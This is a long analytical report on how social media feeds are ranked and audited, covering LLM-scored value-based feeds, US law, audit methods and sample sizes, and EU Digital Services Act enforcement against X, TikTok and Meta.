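A platform is in the best position to act because it controls the phone app, can draw on every available post, and can change the ranking for everyone at once. It can also reverse its policy without giving users a vote, as Meta, Facebook's owner, did with political posts. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting these posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares, according to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In January 2025, when Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, it also said it would rank political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, and recommend more political content.

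A cross-partisan crowd is harder for a platform's owner to control. If a feed favours posts that both sides approve of, nobody has to define a good post. But the crowd can reject a true claim that embarrasses one side, as it does in Community Notes. It may also fail small groups. If a religious minority makes up 2% of users and most people on both sides are indifferent to its complaints, its posts will score badly even if they are fair.

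Legislators can set rules that stay in force when a platform changes owners, but they also have the most to gain from burying criticism. In the United States, the Constitution sharply limits what they can require platforms to do.

Leaving the choice to users avoids most of these problems, because a person who downranks angry posts in their own feed has consented to the change and silences nobody else. But it is hard to turn a user's vague wish into a ranking.

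### Ranking by a user's stated values

The system built by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gives users a slider for each of the 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and power. Each slider runs from −1 (show me less) to +1 (show me more). GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the system adds up the results:

Score = sum of (slider setting × strength of the value in the post)

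Suppose a user sets caring to +1, power to −0.5 and everything else to zero. Four invented posts would rank like this:

| Post | Caring | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour collects for a food bank | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A furious account of a family's eviction | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A senator boasts about opening a hospital | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A call to crush the other party | 0 | 6 | −3 |

The angry post about the eviction ranks second because the formula scores what a post supports, not its tone. This partly answers the objection about justified anger, but it also means someone who wants a calmer feed may not get one.

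In the first test, 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved several did so about 62% of the time. So people can tell that the sliders change the feed, but many can't distinguish the result from their ordinary feed when they move several. Both tests measured recognition in a single session, so they don't show whether people would prefer the new feed after a month.

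*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers users a longer list of values. The team started with 145 values from six academic lists, removed those an LLM couldn't judge from a single post, and merged near-duplicates, which left 78. Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from the user's X feed, has GPT-4o-mini rate each chosen value as absent, weak or strong in each post, and reorders the posts with the same kind of sum. This takes five to ten seconds. Of 12 people interviewed, 10 preferred the full list to a shorter one.

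Someone also has to decide which values go into the library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest either a committee that reviews new values or an open system that accepts anything within set rules, but they don't choose between them. Giving users control therefore still leaves some decisions about values to whoever chooses and defines the options.

### Asking for a feed in plain language

Bonsai does away with the menu. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, built it for Bluesky, and it works in four steps:

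1. The user describes the feed they want, for example "new research on quantum computing" without "outrage-farming content". An LLM turns this into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit, which the user can edit.
2. The system collects recent posts from those sources.
3. An LLM scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's instructions, and removes any post that scores 0.
4. The system ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity. Each post earns points for its place in each ranking, and the user decides how much each ranking counts.

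Popularity here means likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies, so choosing the "Trending" setting brings back much of engagement ranking.

Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. One experienced feed builder said it did in five minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. Other people checked a sample of posts against the users' instructions and judged that 70% were relevant and 7% should have been filtered out. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile, and five were content after a few edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave it up or built a different one. If keen Bluesky users find building a feed tiring, most people probably won't do it.

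### Choosing someone else's algorithm

Bluesky lets people use feeds that others have built. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of posts about academic papers, explains how this works. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to an outside server, which returns a ranked list of posts. The server can use any method to produce the list, from keyword matching to machine learning. In *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), Bluesky's developers see the problem as opaque, centrally controlled algorithms rather than algorithms in general, and they want an open "marketplace" of algorithms.

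Bluesky now has more than 45 million users and over 100,000 custom feeds, but *Bluesky* (2024), an early study of the network, found that the average feed had attracted only two likes. Most feeds still work by matching keywords. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 people who make feeds and two who build tools for them, and found that they work as unpaid hobbyists. They get little feedback and lack Bluesky's detailed data on users' behaviour, which makes it hard to compete with a big platform's recommendations.

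Feed makers disagree about whether to make a profit. Good feeds may vanish when unpaid makers lose interest, but makers who sell advertising will have the same reason as Facebook to hold people's attention. Every outside service that receives user data also adds a privacy risk.

### Would people choose less hostile feeds or more congenial ones?

The evidence suggests that users would choose to see more prosocial content and less toxic content. Alexandria's users tended to uprank cheerfulness, compassion, accuracy and broad-mindedness. In a system with 19 sliders, people who could move all of them boosted concern for others far more than status and success. Of the 36 feeds that people built with Bonsai, 15 included instructions to filter something out, often because it was toxic or upsetting.

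But the requests could also be partisan. One Bonsai user asked for neutral sources but accepted a little liberal bias and ruled out conservative outlets. Another admitted to already living in an echo chamber but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". This fits the simulation by Milli and colleagues, in which giving people the posts they asked for made their feeds less hostile but more one-sided.

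People may also describe a more virtuous feed to a researcher than they would use in private, since few would tell a stranger that they want less honesty. Some of the apparent virtue also came from the options users were given. Alexandria had to leave out diversity of content because a single post can't be diverse, so its users could not ask for the quality most likely to break up an echo chamber.

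Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down, based on how common that value is across the whole population's feeds. A less restrictive option is to let people choose freely and use bridging only to break ties, much as Milli and colleagues used low hostility as a tiebreaker.

Controls matter only if people use them, and at most platforms represented at the workshop, only a few percent of users used any beyond following accounts. By Meta's own figures, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. An optional prosocial feed would therefore probably reach few people, and perhaps not the angriest ones. A platform could make it the default and let anyone switch it off, but the company would then again be choosing values for most of its users.

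### Does it pay to look beyond engagement?

Companies have good commercial reasons to rank posts by predicted engagement. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. But workshop participants generally believed that adding measures of quality to the ranking keeps more people on a platform in the long run, and the public evidence partly supports this.

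Facebook removed many of its quality measures for a random group of users. After a month, these people were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube downranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

These delays may explain why companies neglect such changes. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In a test that short, YouTube's improvement would have looked like a loss.

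Surveys are another source of signals. A platform asks a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds the practice "far from pervasive" in the industry, so the workshop probably attracted companies that were already interested. The predictions are weak, typically correlating at about 0.2 with people's real answers, but they can still be useful in aggregate. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

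These results support filtering out junk more than bridging political divides, because clickbait annoys people of every party, but they may enjoy a clever insult to the other side. In the best evidence on prosocial ranking itself, time spent rose slightly on one platform and fell slightly on two. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is right that we shouldn't assume platforms have already found the best trade-off between profit and social benefit. But a company that is free to choose will want stronger evidence before it changes its main feed.

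### What platforms have changed since January 2025

Meta has moved furthest on surveys. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. A model predicts this rating for every video, and the feed modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, while content that broke Meta's rules fell by 0.34%. Meta therefore found a signal beyond clicks that also increased engagement, but the question covers only the user's interests, so a person fascinated by partisan insults could truthfully answer 5.

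Meta has also begun to let people tune their feeds. In December 2025, Instagram introduced a page where users can see and edit the topics that shape the short videos they see in Reels. Threads, Meta's rival to X, followed in early 2026 with a feature that changes a user's feed for three days in response to a written request. Bluesky is testing an AI tool for building custom feeds. These products are similar to Bonsai in aim, though users can specify topics more easily than tone.

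X has made many small changes, but few that pursue a social goal. In July 2026 it began boosting replies from people a user follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. It has also raised the penalty for posts that a user is likely to mark "not interested". According to Mick, the weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. But the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to about 0.71, so the penalty fell relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to 79.

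Mick also found a rule in the code that X had switched off. It would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%. X calls the rule "negativity", but it applies when a post gets more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, or an unusual number of clicks on its link. It doesn't check whether the post is hostile, so it would catch some outrage but also appeals for missing children and useful news stories.

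Smaller platforms, which don't have a business the size of Meta's to protect, have been bolder. Dailymotion, a video platform, announced a feed in 2023 that includes videos on subjects the user likes but with a different opinion. Sparkable, a non-profit network, favours posts that get high ratings from people who have previously disagreed with each other.

### What could American law require?

If platforms won't adopt prosocial ranking voluntarily, a US legislature would struggle to force them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate and rank posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis. But the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance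 of views. A law ordering Facebook to uprank bridging posts would probably fail for the same reason.

The Court did not decide how much the Constitution protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform that ranks posts by its own idea of a good conversation could have a stronger claim to protection than one that only predicts clicks. States may therefore have more freedom to restrict engagement ranking than to prescribe a replacement. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court declined to block most of a California law that bars platforms from giving children personalised feeds without a parent's consent.

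In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself if it tells an AI to remove "hateful" content and lets the model decide what counts as hateful. By that reasoning, a platform that writes detailed instructions for its ranking model would have stronger First Amendment protection than one that gives it a single vague word.

Protecting a platform's curation as speech can also expose the platform to liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, so the federal law shielding platforms from lawsuits over their users' posts did not cover those recommendations. If other courts agree, a company that openly promotes posts it considers good for society may have to defend itself in court when one of them causes harm.

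## How can outsiders check what a curation algorithm does?

No matter who sets a feed's goals, people outside the company need a way to check whether the feed meets them and how else it affects users. Some methods show only what a platform recommends. Others measure effects on people but need more volunteers than most research teams can recruit. The European Union now requires the largest platforms to give researchers internal data, but by May 2026 no researcher had received any.

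### Six ways to audit a feed

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | What the platform recommends to an account with a given history | Whether anyone's opinions change | Unrealistic behaviour |
| Data donation | What real people watched or clicked, including on phones | What the feed offered and they ignored | Volunteers who differ from other users |
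| Browser extension | How a changed feed affects what people see, do and think | Effects on phones, or of changing everyone's feed | Desktop users only, many of whom drop out |
| Experiment run with a platform | The same effects, inside the app and on a large scale | Anything the company won't test | Ranking that changes during the study |
| Published source code | Which signals count, and how much | What users actually see | Code that differs from what is running |
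| Platform's own figures | Trends across all users | Whatever the company chose not to publish | Selective reporting |

Sock puppets behave more realistically if they copy a real person's viewing history, as Hosseinmardi's did. They also need repeat runs, because YouTube can recommend different videos to two accounts with identical histories. With only one account per political position, an auditor can't tell bias from chance. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran each comparison 2.6 times on average.

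Bots can also imitate people who rarely volunteer for studies. Only 1.12% of the viewing histories in Hosseinmardi's sample consisted mostly of far-right videos, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 11 such histories.

In data donation, people give researchers a copy of their own platform records, which European privacy law lets them request. These records often list only what someone watched, so they leave out recommendations the person didn't follow. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that studies that track people's browsing can also miss extreme recommendations that people ignored.

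Outsiders can use published code to test claims about a curation algorithm's formula, but people who read X's code could not always tell which rules were switched on.

A platform's own figures often lack the total needed to interpret them. TikTok told the EU that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that it was unclear whether the labels covered all the AI-generated videos on the platform. TikTok could be labelling nearly all of them or only a small fraction.

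An experiment run with a platform avoids most of these problems, but the company still controls the feed. Meta's emergency changes in 2020 altered the ranking that academics were using as their baseline. Researchers who work with a platform should insist on a dated log of every ranking change made during the study, and on the right to publish it.

### How many people does an experiment need?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect on affective polarization of about 0.03 SD. The standard formula for detecting an effect with two groups of equal size is:

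People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size (80% power). For an effect of 0.03 SD, the study needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people.

A study with 500 people per group would detect a true effect of 0.03 SD only about 8% of the time. Its margin of error would be about 0.12 SD, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with an effect four times the real one. A significant result would exaggerate the effect, because only estimates of at least 0.12 SD would count as significant.

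Repeated measures reduce the number of people needed. People differ far more from each other in how they feel about the other party than a feed is likely to change them in a few months. If researchers survey everyone before and after, they can allow for where each person started. When the two sets of answers have a correlation of *r*, the number needed falls to:

Original number × (1 − *r*²)

If the correlation between surveys is 0.8, each group needs 36% of 17,400 people, or about 6,300. A second follow-up survey would reduce this to about 4,500 if every pair of surveys had the same correlation. Stray and colleagues surveyed people when they signed up and twice afterwards, and also put one survey question into their feeds each week.

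By the same arithmetic, the Challenge was too small to pick a winner. Each ranker had about 1,400 users. Even if every user had answered a survey before and after, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, the trial could reliably have told two rankers apart only if their effects differed by at least about 0.06 SD. The largest difference between any two was 0.033 SD.

Dropouts push the number of recruits needed back up. Only 22% of the people who installed the Challenge's extension answered the last survey. At that rate, a trial would need about 58,000 installations to finish with 6,300 people in each of two groups. Such trials are also hard to design and run. Ceren Budak, who ran the trial with Stray and colleagues, lectured in 2026 on the difficulty of choosing outcomes, building the content filters and coordinating so many institutions.

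Platforms can run much larger experiments, and some already do. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg obtained. TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A group that size could reveal effects far smaller than 0.03 SD. The control group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The changes might not have saved him, but his death shows why an experiment on a safety feature needs outside ethical review and a rule for stopping early.

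### What should an audit of a prosocial ranker measure?

An audit should first measure exposure, because a ranker can affect people only by changing what they see. Auditors should count both the hostile posts the ranker demoted and the harmless ones it demoted by mistake. People should label a random sample of posts for this count, because a classifier's own labels wouldn't reveal its mistakes.

Auditors should report people's feelings towards each party separately, since a single polarization score would hide any drop in people's warmth towards their own party. They should measure well-being with screening questionnaires, because asking people whether they liked the feed would probably have missed the apparent harm from hiding toxic posts.

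Auditors should measure engagement on phones and on rival platforms as well as in the altered feed. Otherwise they could think users are spending less time online when they have only moved to Reddit.

Measuring errors by language and group is expensive because abuse is rare. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 0.29% of Twitter posts were hateful. At that rate, auditors would have to label about 34,500 random posts in each language to find 100 hateful ones. They can save money by sampling more heavily from posts that the classifier scored highly, but they also need to sample low-scoring posts to find the hate it missed.

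Auditors should also recruit targets of abuse separately, since a general sample will contain too few of them. They should ask these people whether they feel safer, whether they keep posting, and whether the ranker hid any threats they needed to see. A platform could measure the effect on creators by introducing the ranker one region at a time and tracking what they post.

All of this should continue for at least six months, so that any novelty wears off. The auditors should then restore the old feed for some people and keep measuring, because a prosocial ranker could have lasting effects, as X's algorithm did.

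### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has extra rules for services with more than 45 million users in the EU, a tenth of the population. These rules applied to about 25 services by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

Each of these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and take steps to reduce them. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, minors and fundamental rights. Each company must also pay for an independent audit. These duties cover a ranking algorithm if it contributes to such a risk, but the law doesn't require companies to reduce affective polarization or rank posts with any particular goal.

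Scott and Jahangir warn that the resulting documents don't show whether companies are keeping users safe. The documents measure each company against the risks listed in the law, so a platform could get a good audit for having a process to reduce hostility even if users see as much of it as before. Auditors do sometimes reject a client's arguments. Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but Pornhub refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

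Large platforms must also offer a feed that is not based on profiling, which means using personal data to infer what someone is like or wants. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (September 2026) that platforms should present the feed options equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one. It also said that platforms should stop collecting data to profile someone while that person is using the non-profiled feed.

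A feed option without profiling lets people avoid personalised ranking, but it doesn't necessarily give them a better feed. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources than the personalised one. A prosocial ranker that scored each post the same way for everyone might also qualify as an option without profiling, since it would need no data about the reader's tastes.

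### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has been quicker to penalise a lack of transparency than to rule on how feeds rank posts.

In December 2025 the European Commission found that X had broken the law, partly by failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) puts the fine at €120 million. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised eligible researchers free access to public data, faster decisions on their applications, and terms of service that don't forbid scraping (collecting public posts automatically).

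X has six months to carry out the plan, and an external audit will follow. The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the proposed audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points, so it will bear much of the blame if the audit is weak.

The Commission is also investigating X over Grok, which altered photographs of real people, including children, to sexualise them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) asks what regulators can achieve on more contested content if they can't enforce the law against images of child sexual abuse. That is a fair worry for prosocial ranking, where people disagree even about what counts as harm.

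The most important case for feeds is against TikTok. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that the "For You" feed breaks the law by drawing people into rabbit holes. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of topics that can do harm when repeated endlessly. Officials told reporters that, as far as they knew, no regulator had previously taken such action against an engagement-based recommendation system.

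Martin reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

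The European Commission's case against TikTok rests on the claims that its feed keeps recommending the same kind of video and that this repetition damages mental health. Tests of the feed can show the repetition, and independent audits have found similar narrowing on some topics. Showing the damage requires evidence about people, and the Commission has not published enough for outsiders to judge it. Officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't adjust their feeds to pass, which is sensible but prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and it has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

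The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. It has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone. Ranking by stated preferences could make feeds more one-sided, so regulators should test for that too.

Meta faces several cases. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendations, infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications among the features at issue. In November, Meta made binding commitments to improve how people report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. It has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal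 content*.

A third case, over scam advertisements, shows a weakness of annual risk reports. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission says the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four reports, even where Meta had identified it. If that is right, Meta could keep reporting a problem every year without fixing it.

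### What have researchers obtained?

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts. For anything else, they must apply to a national regulator to become "vetted researchers". According to European Commission (2025) guidance, applicants on either route must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data, and vetted researchers must also belong to a research institution.

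The vetted route could fill some of the biggest gaps in existing audits. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says the route covers recommendation histories and internal documents. With both recommendations and viewing records, researchers could see what people ignored as well as what they watched, without relying on volunteers or leaving out phone use. These records still wouldn't show how a different feed would have affected people's views. The results of a platform's own experiments might, but it is not yet clear whether regulators will approve requests for them.

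One team applied for data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day applications opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) recounts that the team heard on 19 February that it had failed five of the seven criteria, including proving its independence from commercial interests and its ability to keep the data secure. The instructions were probably unclear, since even people who had practised the process failed most of the criteria.

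Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, with a focus on risks such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official says in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving. The system had not yet produced any evidence about feeds, though seven months is too short to call it a failure.

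Outsiders have been able to request public data for longer, with mixed results. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that in the first year, application forms were inconsistent, requests stalled and the data was poor. X's fine gives other platforms a reason to improve.

### Access outside the EU

Researchers elsewhere have mostly lost access. X ended free academic use of its data interface in 2023 and now charges for it, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026) points out in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that losing access makes it harder to tell whether new protections work, such as the time limits for American teenagers that Meta agreed to in a legal settlement. In September 2026, a British taskforce for which Boutopoulou worked concluded that researchers still face "significant barriers" (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes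 final report on improving access to social media data*).

A platform can close the accounts of researchers who collect data without permission, or sue them for breaking its terms. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political advertisements from volunteers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly for scraping posts. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, but the threat of a long lawsuit may still deter a university or a small charity. X has promised the EU that it will let eligible researchers scrape public posts, but a British or American team checking the same feed may still have to choose between paying X, asking volunteers for help and risking a lawsuit.
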